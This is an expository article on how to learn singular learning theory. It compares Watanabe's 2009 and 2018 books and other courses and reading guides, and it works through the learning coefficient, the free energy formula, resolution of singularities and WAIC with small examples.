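# Curricula, lecture series and textbooks for learning singular learning theory

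## What a student of singular learning theory has to learn

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of how Bayesian statistical models learn from data. Sumio Watanabe, of the Tokyo Institute of Technology and later the RIKEN research institute, developed it from the late 1990s for models in which many different parameter settings describe the same distribution. Neural networks are the best-known example. Watanabe wanted to solve problems in Bayesian statistics (Furman, 2025, *Introduction to singular learning theory*). Around 2023, researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend, became interested in the theory too. They hoped it would explain what a neural network learns during training and when. The research organisation Timaeus launched in October 2023 and made work on the theory its first priority. One of its main uncertainties was whether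 anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at sufficient scale.

Newcomers now come from machine learning, physics and pure mathematics, and few of them know all the mathematics used in Watanabe's proofs. The courses differ mainly in what they teach first and what they let students accept without proof.

### Models, parameters and the truth

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each value of a parameter w. The parameter is a list of d numbers. In a neural network these are the weights, and d can be in the billions. The data X₁, …, Xₙ are independent draws from the true distribution q(x), which the modeller does not know.

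A Bayesian modeller begins with a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameters that does not depend on the data. The modeller then multiplies the prior by the likelihood, p(X₁|w) × … × p(Xₙ|w), and rescales the product so that its total is one. The result is the posterior, which describes how plausible each parameter is given the data.

The distance between a parameter and the truth is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

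K(w) = ∫ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x|w) ) dx

K(w) is the average log-likelihood lost per observation by using p(x|w) in place of the true distribution q(x). It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two distributions agree. If K(w) is zero for some parameter, the true distribution is realisable by the model. If not, Watanabe measures K from the best parameter.

The Fisher information matrix measures how fast the distribution p(x|w) changes as each parameter varies. Its entry in row j and column k is the average, under p(x|w), of the product of the derivatives of log p(x|w) with respect to wⱼ and wₖ. If the matrix has a zero eigenvalue, w can move in some direction without changing the distribution to first order. A model is regular if no two values of w give the same distribution and the matrix is invertible everywhere. Otherwise it is singular.

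Texts differ slightly in how they use "regular" and "singular", which can confuse a reader who moves between them. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, defines the terms by the true distribution q(x) as well as the model p(x|w). He calls q(x) regular for p(x|w) if there is a single best parameter and the matrix of second derivatives of the loss is positive definite there. Under this definition, the same model can be regular for one true distribution and singular for another.

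Neural networks are singular because, when a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the function the network computes. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives a long list of other singular models, including mixtures of normal distributions, matrix factorisations, Boltzmann machines and hidden Markov models. Classical statistics approximates the posterior by a Gaussian around the best parameter, but in singular models the best parameters can form curves and surfaces, and then no Gaussian fits the posterior.

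### One family of distributions, written twice

Zach Furman, a researcher at the University of Melbourne and Timaeus, published a set of exercises in August 2024. The online forum LessWrong lists them among the introductions on its *Singular Learning Theory* page. Two of the exercises show the central idea using no math harder than a square root.

The normal distributions with variance 1 and unknown mean μ form a regular model, because the Fisher information, here a single number, is 1 for every μ. If the true mean is 0, then K(μ) = μ²/2. The parameters that are almost right, meaning those with K(μ) below a small tolerance ε, lie between −√(2ε) and √(2ε). The length of this interval shrinks as ε^(1/2), from 0.28 at ε = 0.01 to 0.028 at ε = 0.0001.

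The same family can also be written with mean μ³. Each distribution still appears exactly once, since every real number has one real cube root. But K(μ) is now μ⁶/2, and the Fisher information is 9μ⁴, which vanishes at μ = 0, so the model is singular. The length of the interval where K(μ) < ε now shrinks as ε^(1/6). It is 1.04 for ε = 0.01 and 0.48 for ε = 0.0001, so making ε a hundred times smaller only roughly halves the length.

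These exponents are the learning coefficients of the two models, λ = 1/2 and λ = 1/6. In general, let V(ε) be the prior probability of the parameters with K(w) < ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the learning coefficient, also called the real log canonical threshold or RLCT, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1, because its nearly optimal parameters fill an ellipsoid whose radius is proportional to √ε. So 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters, and the μ³ model has a third of one.

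A multiplicity above 1 requires at least two parameters. Suppose the mean is a product ab, with a and b distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, and the true mean is again 0. Then K = a²b²/2 is zero along the lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin and form what geometers call a singularity. The fraction of the square where K is below ε is δ(1 − log δ), where δ = √(2ε). For small ε, this scales as ε^(1/2) times a logarithmic factor, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1.

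The prior usually doesn't affect λ, as long as it is smooth and positive at the true parameters. Watanabe singles out Jeffreys' prior as an exception. It weights each parameter by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, so it is zero at singularities, and it raises λ to at least d/2. In the μ³ model it is proportional to μ², and repeating the calculation with that weight gives λ = 1/2 again.

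### The free energy formula

The free energy is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the data, averaged over the prior:

Fₙ = −log ∫ φ(w) p(X₁|w) × … × p(Xₙ|w) dw

Statisticians use it to choose between models, and the lower value wins. Watanabe's main theorem describes how it grows with the amount of data. When the truth is realisable,

F ≈ nS + λ log n

Here S is the entropy of the true distribution, the average of −log q(x), so nS is the expected negative log probability of the data under the true distribution. The term λ log n is added because the parameter is not known in advance. Its form follows, roughly, from the volume law. With n observations, the data cannot distinguish parameters whose total loss nK(w) is below about 1, so the posterior concentrates on the region K(w) < 1/n. The prior probability of that region is about n^(−λ), and its negative log is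 λ log n. A proof must also account for the randomness of the data, which takes far more work.

For the two normal models at n = 10,000, nS is about 14,189 in both, since both contain the truth. The complexity term λ log n is about 4.6 for the model with mean μ and 1.5 for the model with mean μ³. Because free energies are logarithms, this difference of 3.1 means that the singular model gives the data about 21 times the probability, apart from a constant factor that depends on the priors. In the Bayesian setting, the average loss on new data also depends on λ, exceeding the best possible loss by about λ/n.

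*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states the longer form of the expansion, which subtracts (m − 1) log log n and leaves an error that stays bounded in probability. For the model with mean ab at n = 10,000, the extra term takes 2.2 off a complexity term of 4.6, which is nearly half. Watanabe had already proved this result in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (1999), and also showed that 2λ is smaller than the number of parameters in non-regular models such as neural networks.

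The formula depends on assumptions that are easy to miss. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) sets out the main ones: an analytic log density ratio (one that a convergent power series represents near each parameter) and mild conditions on the parameter space and the prior. A further condition, on the variance of the log-likelihood, can fail when the truth is both unrealisable and singular for the model. Watanabe warns in his 2022 review that the free energy then behaves differently.

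The formula also describes the limit of large n, and n can have to be very large before the formula is accurate. Suppose the true parameter of the μ³ model is 0.1 instead of 0. The Fisher information there is positive, so λ is 1/2. But the true mean is only 0.001, and 10,000 observations determine a mean to within about 0.01. At that sample size, the data don't distinguish the true mean from 0, and the free energy grows much as it would with λ = 1/6. It grows as λ = 1/2 predicts only beyond about a million observations. A student who has learned λ only as a property of exact singular points will misread cases like this, which matter for trained networks because their data is always finite.

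The formula also describes learning in stages. Watanabe shows that if the parameter space is divided into regions, each with its own best loss and its own λ, the overall free energy is close to the lowest of the regional ones. For example, a simple but inaccurate region might have free energy 0.5n + 2 log n, and a more complex but accurate one 0.3n + 20 log n. The simple region has the lower free energy until n reaches about 570, when the posterior moves suddenly to the accurate one. This is called a phase transition. Much of the interest from alignment rests on the hope that something similar happens while a network trains. Watanabe's result doesn't establish this, because training by gradient descent is not Bayesian updating.

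### The contributing subjects

Calculating λ = 1/6 took a square root's worth of mathematics because K was already a power of one variable. For a real model K is a tangled function of many variables, and the general theory borrows from several fields to deal with it:

- Bayesian statistics is for stating the problem: what the prior, posterior and free energy are, and why a low free energy or a low loss on new data is worth having.
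- Real algebraic geometry is for resolution of singularities, a change of variables, which Heisuke Hironaka proved always to exist, that turns K(w) locally into a product of even powers, so that λ can be read off the exponents.
- Zeta functions and Schwartz distributions (generalised functions such as Dirac's delta) are for getting from those exponents to the volume law.
- Empirical process theory is for random data: it controls the gap between K(w) and its estimate from a sample at all parameters at once, including those near a singularity.
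- Statistical physics is for intuition and vocabulary, since the posterior has the same mathematical form as an equilibrium state and the free energy the same form as its namesake in physics.
- Sampling methods and machine-learning practice are for estimating λ in models too large for anyone to calculate it, above all through the local learning coefficient (LLC), the version for a small neighbourhood of one trained parameter that *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) develops.

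Several of these fields lead to the same number, λ. The online notes *Introduction to Singular Learning Theory* give six equivalent definitions of it, including ones based on the volume law, the growth of the free energy and the largest pole of a zeta function, ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw. For the μ³ model with a uniform prior between −1 and 1, the integral is 2^(−z)/(6z + 1). Its pole is at z = −1/6, and λ is the negative of that, 1/6. The rule from geometry for a single variable raised to the power 2k, with a smooth positive prior, is λ = 1/(2k), which also gives 1/6 when k = 3. Pepin Lehalleur (2025), in *Singular learning theory and machine learning*, motivated the local coefficient in one lecture from Bayesian statistics, singularity theory, information theory and statistical physics. A course can therefore start from almost any of these fields and still reach λ.

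Hironaka's theorem is the topic that almost nobody outside algebraic geometry has encountered. Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 478*, reports that AI agents working under a researcher at the nonprofit Resolution wrote a computer-checkable proof of it in about a week, using roughly 600,000 lines of the proof language Lean. This proof shows that the theorem can be trusted, but a student still has to learn how to use it.

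### Seven routes

Two of the seven main routes are books by Watanabe. *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009), nicknamed the grey book, develops the theory with proofs, and *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018), the green book, approaches it from statistical practice. Shaowei Lin's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics*, is about calculating the coefficients. The LessWrong reading list *Singular Learning Theory* includes all three.

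People also learn the theory through seminars, summits, reading guides and mentored fellowships. The mathematician Daniel Murfet leads a seminar on Watanabe's theory at metauni, an online community that meets inside the game platform Roblox. Its recordings include a session on the state of scaling laws in late 2022, and the seminar was still on the schedule in May 2025. *Singularities against the Singularity* announced a summit in June and July 2023 that opened with a week of online introductory lectures before moving to Berkeley. Liam Carroll published a written companion, *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, that June. Timaeus's reading guide, *Learn about SLT*, draws on Carroll's companion and has one path for learning the theory and another for running experiments. Learners in mentored fellowships go straight into research. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, an essay on how to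 define the circuits inside neural networks, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) names the mentor who supervised the work in the Iliad Fellowship that November.

A student's options after learning the theory have changed during 2026. Timaeus's leaders joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute in a new nonprofit, Sequent. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported its launch in June, and it soon became Resolution. Resolution does not currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentorship, so students who hope to work there must first become competent researchers elsewhere. It acknowledges that this policy may reduce the opportunities open to people who need mentorship.

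It helps a student to know what a course assumes on the first day, what it leaves out, and what they will be able to do at the end. The last is the hardest to judge from a syllabus, because proving that λ exists for every analytic K, working out a value such as λ = 1/6 by hand, and estimating a learning coefficient for a trained transformer are separate skills, and a student can have one without the others.

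## Proofs first: Watanabe's 2009 book

The 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, contains the full proofs of the theory's main results. Watanabe argued for learning them in the syllabus of his graduate course, *Statistical Learning Theory* (2022), which lists the book as a reference. He wrote that he spent eight years in a company and found that what people there called practical was useless. He said that modern mathematics and a "mathematical mind which cannot be acquired without giving proofs of mathematics one by one" helped him construct new theory. Students had to hand in proofs and heavy calculations to earn credit.

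This is one man's experience, and it concerns people who want to build theory. The book's *Preface* (2009) gives a more general reason. Watanabe writes that in models such as neural networks, the knowledge to be found in the data corresponds to a singularity. Classical statistics therefore fails at exactly the parameters a researcher cares about, and ignoring a few bad points can't fix it.

Users are advised to replace AIC and BIC, two standard criteria for choosing models, with Watanabe's WAIC and WBIC whenever a model is not regular. Joe Suzuki, a statistician at Osaka University, suspects in *WAIC and WBIC with R Stan* (2023), an exercise textbook on the theory, that most of them simply believe this advice. But the theory does not cover every such model, and people who have never seen the proof have little chance of telling which ones it excludes.

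Watanabe's *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007), which proves several of the same results, points to a case where one condition fails. Suppose a normal distribution has unknown mean w, the true mean is 0, and the prior near 0 is proportional to exp(−1/w²). This prior is smooth, but it vanishes at the true parameter, and no power series represents it there. The minimum of nw²/2 + 1/w² is √(2n), reached at w² = √(2/n). The complexity term in the free energy therefore grows like √(2n) instead of (1/2) log n, which someone who knew only the formula λ log n would have no reason to expect. At n = 10,000, that is about 141 instead of 4.6.

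### The eight chapters

A university reading course built on the book, also called *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, lists its contents with page numbers.

| Chapter | Pages | Main topics | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 1–47 | Models, estimation methods, four main formulas, probability | States the results |
| 2. Singularity theory | 48–76 | Analytic functions, resolution of singularities, manifolds | Turns K(w) into a product of powers |
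| 3. Algebraic geometry | 77–104 | Rings and ideals, projective space, blow-ups | Builds the change of variables |
| 4. Zeta function and singular integral | 105–132 | Schwartz distributions, Mellin transform, state density | Gets from exponents to the volume law |
| 5. Empirical processes | 133–157 | Convergence in law, Gaussian processes | Controls the randomness of the data |
| 6. Singular learning theory | 158–216 | Likelihood ratio, free energy, estimation errors | Proves the four main formulas |
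| 7. Singular learning machines | 217–248 | Three-layer neural networks, mixtures, Bayesian networks, hidden Markov models | Applies them |
| 8. Singular statistics | 249–276 | Information criteria, hypothesis tests, sampling the posterior | Draws out statistical methods |

Chapters 2 to 5 introduce their fields in a total of 110 pages, though a mathematics department might give each field its own course. The reading course quotes Watanabe as writing that "No specialized mathematical knowledge is necessary to read this book", because each chapter introduces its own concepts. The syllabus of his own course, however, requires calculus, complex function theory and probability, and warns several times that the lectures are not an easy introduction.

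The book's best teaching device is the set of four main formulas. Watanabe (2009), in *Introduction*, the first chapter, gives an overview before developing the rigorous foundation, and the formulas are part of it. The four sections of chapter 6 then take them up in the same order. A reader who gets lost in Schwartz distributions can turn back and see which formula needs them. In words, the formulas are:

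- After a suitable change of variables, the log likelihood ratio of every singular model has the same standard form.
- The free energy grows as λ log n, apart from smaller terms, and −λ is the largest pole of the model's zeta function.
- Errors on the training data predict errors on new data, even if nobody knows the true distribution.
- For methods that choose a single parameter, such as maximum likelihood, the error on new data and the error on training data are mirror images.

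### From K(w) to a product of powers

The modeller never observes K(w), only its estimate from the sample, Kₙ(w), which is the average of log(q(Xᵢ)/p(Xᵢ|w)) over the data. The proof has to evaluate the integral

Z = ∫ exp(−nKₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

for large n. Its negative log is the free energy minus a term that depends only on the true distribution. Parameters with K(w) above a fixed positive number contribute almost nothing once n is large, so only the neighbourhood of the true parameters matters.

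Hironaka's theorem then gives new coordinates u, with w = g(u), in which K is locally a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) × … × u_d^(2k_d). In the same coordinates, the prior times the volume factor from the change of variables (the Jacobian) is |u₁^h₁ × … × u_d^h_d| times a positive smooth function. Each coordinate patch has its own whole numbers k and h.

The smallest case that needs this step is a regular one. For two independent normal observations with means w₁ and w₂, both truly 0, K = (w₁² + w₂²)/2. This is a sum of powers, but the proof needs a product. Setting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ gives K = u₁²(1 + u₂²)/2. The factor (1 + u₂²)/2 is never zero, so k₁ = 1, and the Jacobian |u₁| gives h₁ = 1. This substitution is a blow-up, which replaces the origin with the set of all lines through it. A second patch, with the two coordinates swapped, covers the one line that the first misses.

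Newcomers from machine learning usually don't know about manifolds, projective space or working in patches. They also may not see at first why the parameter set has to be compact. Watanabe needs compactness so that finitely many patches are enough, and he needs K to be analytic because Hironaka's theorem, which he uses without proving, covers analytic functions. A realistic model can require many blow-ups in a row, and finding them is a separate skill, which Lin's thesis teaches.

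### Reading off λ and m

In the new coordinates, the integral that defines the zeta function ζ(z) splits into integrals of pure powers. Over the unit cube, each of these is a product of factors 1/(2kⱼz + hⱼ + 1), up to smooth corrections. A factor with kⱼ above zero has its pole at z = −(hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). So λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it. For the two means this gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which is the d/2 that a regular model has. This step uses complex analysis, especially analytic continuation, because the integral diverges at the poles.

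Anyone who can do this calculation can check other people's. *Illustrating Watanabe's Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model* blows up K ≈ a²μ²/2 and gets u₁⁴u₂²/2 with Jacobian |u₁|. The candidates for λ are (1 + 1)/4 and (0 + 1)/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The original a²μ²/2 was already a product of powers, so it gives the same λ and m directly. The results agree because λ and m do not depend on the choice of resolution.

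Pepin Lehalleur's 2024 lecture slides, *Singular Learning Theory*, clearly outline this whole route, but they contain an error. They list λ = 1/3 and m = 3 for the function x²y²(x + y)². Setting x = u and y = uv turns the function into u⁶v²(1 + v)², with Jacobian |u|. By the rule, the candidates for λ are 1/3 from u, 1/2 from v and 1/2 from 1 + v. So λ is 1/3, as listed, but m is 1, and it could not be 3 with only two parameters.

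### From the poles to the volume law

The state density v(t) measures how much prior probability lies at each value t of K(w). Watanabe writes it as ∫ δ(t − K(w)) φ(w) dw, where δ is Dirac's delta. This expression makes sense only in the theory of Schwartz distributions, which chapter 4 introduces briefly.

The zeta function equals ∫ t^z v(t) dt, which is the Mellin transform of the state density v. Inverting the transform shows that, for small t, v(t) behaves like t^(λ−1) (−log t)^(m−1). For the earlier model with mean ab, the zeta function is 2^(−z)/(2z + 1)². Its double pole at −1/2 produces the logarithm in the state density, which is exactly −log(2t)/(2√(2t)).

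Integrating v(t) from 0 to ε gives the volume law. Integrating v(t) against exp(−nt), which is a Laplace transform, gives a constant times n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). If Kₙ were equal to K, the proof would end here, since the negative log of that expression is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant.

A statistician can avoid most of this machinery by reading *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020), which replaces the delta function and the Mellin transform with ordinary conditional probability. It first takes the distribution of the product of powers, then the distribution of the parameters given the product's value, and multiplies the two. The proof requires random terms with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. It also starts from K already written as a product of powers, so the reader still needs the geometry.

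### Random data

Kₙ(w) equals K(w) on average, but the posterior depends on n times their difference, which is large. The natural way to control the difference is to divide it by √K(w), but at a true parameter both are zero, so the quotient is undefined.

The model with two means shows how serious the problem is. If X̄₁ and X̄₂ are the sample averages, then

(K − Kₙ)/√K = √2 (w₁X̄₁ + w₂X̄₂)/√(w₁² + w₂²)

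The value depends only on the direction of the point (w₁, w₂), so it has a different limit along each line into the origin and no limit at the origin. After the blow-up, each of those lines is a separate point, and the ratio has a definite value at each. Dividing by u^k, which can be negative, also settles the sign. The same change of variables fixes both the geometric problem and the probabilistic one. This is hard to guess from the statement of the theorem and is probably the best reason to read the proof.

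In general, log(q(x)/p(x|g(u))) has a factor u^k, short for u₁^k₁ × … × u_d^k_d. This leads to the standard form, the first main formula:

nKₙ(g(u)) = n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξₙ(u)

As n grows, the random function ξₙ approaches a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The convergence has to hold for the whole function at once, which requires a central limit theorem for functions. Most first courses in probability don't cover this theorem, and chapter 5 develops it in 25 pages.

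Putting the standard form into Z and substituting t = n u^(2k) leaves n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) times a random factor whose distribution settles down as n grows. Taking the negative log and restoring the term that depends only on the truth gives the second main formula:

Fₙ = nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded in probability

where Sₙ is the average of −log q(Xᵢ) over the sample. So the noise affects nSₙ and the last term, and leaves the coefficient of log n alone. *Cheat Sheet*, an online page of definitions, has the same formula and is handy to keep open, though its page references are to the 2018 book.

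Researchers who want to alter the theory's assumptions have to rework this chain. *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) does so for quantum models, with the resolution, the zeta function and the state density in their usual roles. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* takes Watanabe's theorems as given and needs only a short appendix of definitions and conditions.

### Errors on new data

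The average excess loss on new data is the expected increase in the free energy, minus its entropy term, when one more observation arrives. Since λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n, this suggests an excess loss of λ/n. The remainder in the free energy formula could change by more than 1/n from one observation to the next, so this argument is not a proof. The section of chapter 6 on Bayes and Gibbs estimation analyzes the errors directly.

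The third main formula, which Watanabe calls the equations of states, compares two ways to predict. Bayes estimation averages the model's predictions over the posterior, while Gibbs estimation draws one parameter from the posterior and uses that. For the ordinary posterior and large n, the expected errors satisfy

Bayes error on new data = Bayes training error + 2 × (Gibbs training error − Bayes training error)

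In a regular model with d parameters, n times the Bayes training error averages −d/2 and n times the Gibbs training error averages 0. The formula then gives d/2, the classical answer. It is useful for singular models because one can apply it without knowing λ or the true distribution, and WAIC is a criterion based on it.

Watanabe tested it in 2007 on a linear map from six inputs to six outputs, written as a product of two matrices with H hidden units between them. The true map had rank 3, and each of the 25 data sets had 500 observations. With H = 6 the model has 72 parameters, so regular theory would predict an excess loss of 72/1000, or 0.072. Singular theory predicts 0.034 from λ, and the measured average was 0.035. WAIC, which uses only the training data, averaged 0.031, about 10% too low, and varied a lot between data sets, with a standard deviation of 0.010.

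The fourth main formula can be derived in two lines from the standard form. With s = √n u^k, the training loss is s² − sξ. Where ξ is positive, the minimum is at s = ξ/2. The training error there is −ξ²/4 and the error on new data is +ξ²/4, both in units of 1/n. Maximum likelihood also searches the whole set of true parameters for the place where ξ is largest, which is where the noise is easiest to fit. In a singular model that set can be large, which can make the error large. Bayes estimation avoids this search by averaging over the set.

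### How hard the book is

Watanabe's web page, *Singular Learning Theory*, calls the way from algebraic geometry to statistics an "extremely difficult journey back". Timaeus's guide, *Learn about SLT*, describes Watanabe's 2009 book as a research monograph that distils more than a decade of results and is "not an easy book to read". It describes chapter 1 as a coarse account of the ideas behind the proofs and warns that chapters 2 to 5 go through their background "rather quickly".

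Experts struggle too. Around 1999, Suzuki was publishing on algebraic curves and felt confident in both algebraic geometry and Bayesian statistics, but could not follow Watanabe's lecture on the theory at all. Suzuki later expected to write the exercise textbook in half a year, but it took a full year, and starting it revealed that Suzuki had only a surface understanding of the theory. Suzuki also thinks the 2009 book does not discuss the essence of the theory, so even a patient reader may finish the proofs without a clear view of the whole.

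Reader reviews on the bookselling site Desertcart are weak evidence, but their complaints are specific. One reviewer wrote that the equations Watanabe calls easy seldom are, and found typos in a few formulas. Another, who claimed more than enough background in geometry, rated chapter 1 poorly for tedious calculations without motivation. A more favourable reviewer noted that the book works only over the real numbers, which spares the reader most of modern algebraic geometry, but said that readers need a solid background in real and functional analysis.

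Suzuki similarly notes that the theory uses only a small part of each mathematical field it draws on. This suggests that a student's main problem is the number of fields involved. Few people have studied blow-ups, Mellin transforms and Gaussian processes in a single degree, but nobody needs a whole course in any of them to follow the argument.

### What the book leaves out

The table of contents shows no exercise sections. The bookseller Schweitzer tags the book "Worked examples or Exercises", but that label could refer to worked examples alone. Students who want exercises can use Suzuki's hundred problems or the online notes *Singular Learning Theory*, which adapt Watanabe's texts and include solutions.

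The main theorems assume that the truth is realisable, which Watanabe's 2007 article states as the condition that the set of true parameters is not empty. *Equations of States in Statistical Learning* (2009) extends the third formula to unrealisable truths, but only in the regular case. The book does address the issue in a Chapter 7 section on bias and variance, and one of the Desertcart reviewers describes a neural-network example in which the true distribution lies outside the model. The general treatment came with the 2018 book. Its absence from the 2009 book is a serious gap for work on language models, since no network reproduces the distribution of human text exactly.

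The book does not cover training by gradient descent. Its estimation methods are Bayes, Gibbs, maximum likelihood and maximum a posteriori, which chooses the single most probable parameter. The "singular learning process" of chapter 7 is what happens as the number of observations grows, though a reader could easily mistake it for the course of a training run. Carroll's opening post, *DSLT 0: Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, points out this mismatch between Watanabe's Bayesian setting and modern practice, and describes the theory's implications for deep learning as still speculative in 2023.

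The only neural networks listed in the book's table of contents have three layers. The book predates transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, which were introduced in 2017. Its general theorems don't depend on depth, so they apply to a deep network that meets their conditions, but the book has no worked example of one.

### A reading order

Watanabe teaches the subject in roughly the order of the book. In his 2022 course, eight of the fourteen classes covered probability, algebraic geometry and hyperfunctions (which are related to Schwartz distributions) before learning theory began in the tenth. This order is logical, but students spend most of the course on tools whose purpose they have not yet seen. Someone reading the book alone is likely to give up before chapter 6.

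A better plan starts with chapter 1, including the summary of probability in section 1.6 for those who need it. The four formulas are the main thing to learn there, and the examples can wait. Chapter 4 should come next, before the geometry, but only for functions that are already products of powers. The models with mean μ³ and mean ab are enough for practice. The zeta function is then an elementary integral, which makes it clear why K is useful in that form. Pepin Lehalleur's slides follow a similar order, working through a sum of squares and a product of powers before mentioning Hironaka. The part of chapter 4 on b-functions, another algebraic tool for locating the poles, can also wait.

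Chapter 2 and the material on blow-ups in chapter 3 come next, with rings and ideals only as needed. After that a reader can go straight to the first two sections of chapter 6 and assume the convergence of ξₙ. The proof of the free energy formula is the goal of the whole book and is worth reaching early, even with one step missing. Chapter 5 proves this convergence, and the remaining half of chapter 6 relies on it more heavily. Chapter 7 works as a reference for whichever model the reader cares about. Chapter 8 is the easiest to postpone, because the 2018 book covers much of the same statistics at greater length.

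For people who find the mathematics hard, Suzuki recommends copying out the propositions and equations slowly by hand, and doing it again the next day if they still make no sense. The mathematician Kunihiko Kodaira recommended the same method. In his syllabus, Watanabe suggests 200 minutes of private study for each class, or about 47 hours over the course. Suzuki estimates that reading the book, or its 2006 Japanese predecessor, takes about a year, and it is safer for someone without a lecturer to ask to plan for that.

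## Bayesian statistics first: Watanabe's 2018 book and its exercises

The main text for students who start from Bayesian statistics is Watanabe's *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (CRC Press, 2018). CRC Press describes it as a basic introduction for students, researchers and users of Bayesian statistics, and for applied mathematicians. Students who take this route can use the theory long before they can prove it. Even the 2009 book does not prove Hironaka's theorem, and these students accept several more results without proof.

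The case for this order is that a good part of the theory is ordinary calculus and holds for every model, regular or singular. WAIC, one of Watanabe's two criteria for choosing models, is a good example. Let

T(α) = (1/n) Σ log E[p(Xᵢ|w)^α]

where the sum runs over the data and E averages over the posterior. The training loss is −T(1). The leave-one-out cross-validation loss, which scores each observation using predictions from the other n − 1, is exactly T(−1). Expanding both around α = 0 gives

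training loss = −T′(0) − T″(0)/2 − T‴(0)/6 − …

cross-validation loss = −T′(0) + T″(0)/2 − T‴(0)/6 + …

The cross-validation loss equals the training loss plus T″(0), apart from terms of fourth order and higher. T″(0) is the posterior variance of log p(Xᵢ|w), averaged over the data. WAIC is the training loss plus this averaged variance, so it nearly equals the cross-validation loss.

Geometry is needed only to determine how small the neglected terms are. In *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2010) established the equivalence for singular models. His 2022 survey states that the kth derivative of T shrinks as n^(−k/2), so the difference is of order 1/n². A student who accepts that rate can follow every other step and know what WAIC estimates and why.

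### From regular to general posteriors

The 2018 book has ten chapters.

| Chapter | Pages | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition of Bayesian Statistics | 33 | Prior, posterior, generalisation, marginal likelihood |
| 2. Statistical Models | 31 | Normal distribution, regression, neural network, mixtures |
| 3. Basic Formula of Bayesian Observables | 31 | Cumulant generating functions such as T(α) |
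| 4. Regular Posterior Distribution | 35 | Free energy and losses in the classical case |
| 5. Standard Posterior Distribution | 41 | Standard form, state density |
| 6. General Posterior Distribution | 29 | Resolution of singularities, general theory |
| 7. Markov Chain Monte Carlo | 23 | Metropolis, Hamiltonian and Gibbs sampling |
| 8. Information Criteria | 35 | Model selection, choice of hyperparameters |
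| 9. Topics in Bayesian Statistics | 26 | Hypothesis tests, phase transitions, hierarchical models |
| 10. Basic Probability Theory | 15 | Delta function, empirical processes |

Chapters 4 to 6 are the core, and each adds one difficulty. In chapter 4 the posterior is close to a Gaussian and λ = d/2. In chapter 5 the Gaussian approximation fails, but K(w) is already a product of powers, as it is for the models with means μ³ and ab. Chapter 6 covers all other cases by changing variables until K(w) has the chapter 5 form in each coordinate patch. Resolution of singularities first appears in a section heading in chapter 6, after 171 pages, whereas the 2009 book reaches it in chapter 2.

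The guide *Learn about SLT* notes that the 2018 book assumes some technical results from the 2009 book and walks through the proofs of most others. Watanabe's survey covers much the same argument and refers to the 2009 book for the hardest steps, including the extension of the zeta function to the whole complex plane, the calculation that turns its poles into the state density, and the convergence of the random function ξₙ. Chapters 4 and 5 of the 2009 book cover these steps.

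### Relatively finite variance

The 2018 book also covers models that cannot reproduce the true distribution, a case the 2009 book mostly leaves out. Watanabe regards this case as the normal one. The survey treats both the model and the prior as candidates that a person has made up and must therefore check.

Let w₀ be a best parameter, and let

f(x,w) = log( p(x|w₀) / p(x|w) )

This is the amount by which w₀ beats w on the single observation x, and its average over the true distribution is K(w). The function f has relatively finite variance if there is a constant c such that, for every w,

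∫ q(x) f(x,w)² dx ≤ c K(w)

This condition means that a parameter almost as good as the best one on average must also be almost as good on nearly every observation. Without it, two parameters could have the same average loss but very different losses on individual observations, and chance in the sample would determine which one fit better. The condition also implies that all the best parameters give the same distribution.

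The proof needs the condition for one step. In the resolved coordinates K is u^(2k), so the inequality implies that f has a factor u^k. This factor gives the log likelihood ratio its standard form, whether or not the truth is realisable. The free energy formula then holds with the loss of the best parameter in place of the entropy.

On a compact parameter set, the condition holds automatically if the truth is realisable or regular for the model. It can also hold when the truth is neither. Suppose the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, while the model has variance 1 and mean μ³. No value of μ reproduces the truth, and the model is singular at μ = 0. Here K is μ⁶/2 and the average of f² is 4μ⁶ + μ¹²/4, so the inequality holds with c = 8.5 for μ between −1 and 1. The theory therefore applies, and λ is still 1/6.

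It fails after a small change to the model. Let each observation be a point in the plane, normally distributed with variance 1 in each direction. The true mean is (0, 1), but the model allows only means on the parabola (w, w²/2). The squared distance from the parabola to the true mean is 1 + w⁴/4, so the best parameter is w = 0 and K(w) = w⁴/8. But the average of f² is close to w² for small w. At w = 0.1 it is about 800 times K, and the ratio grows without limit as w approaches 0.

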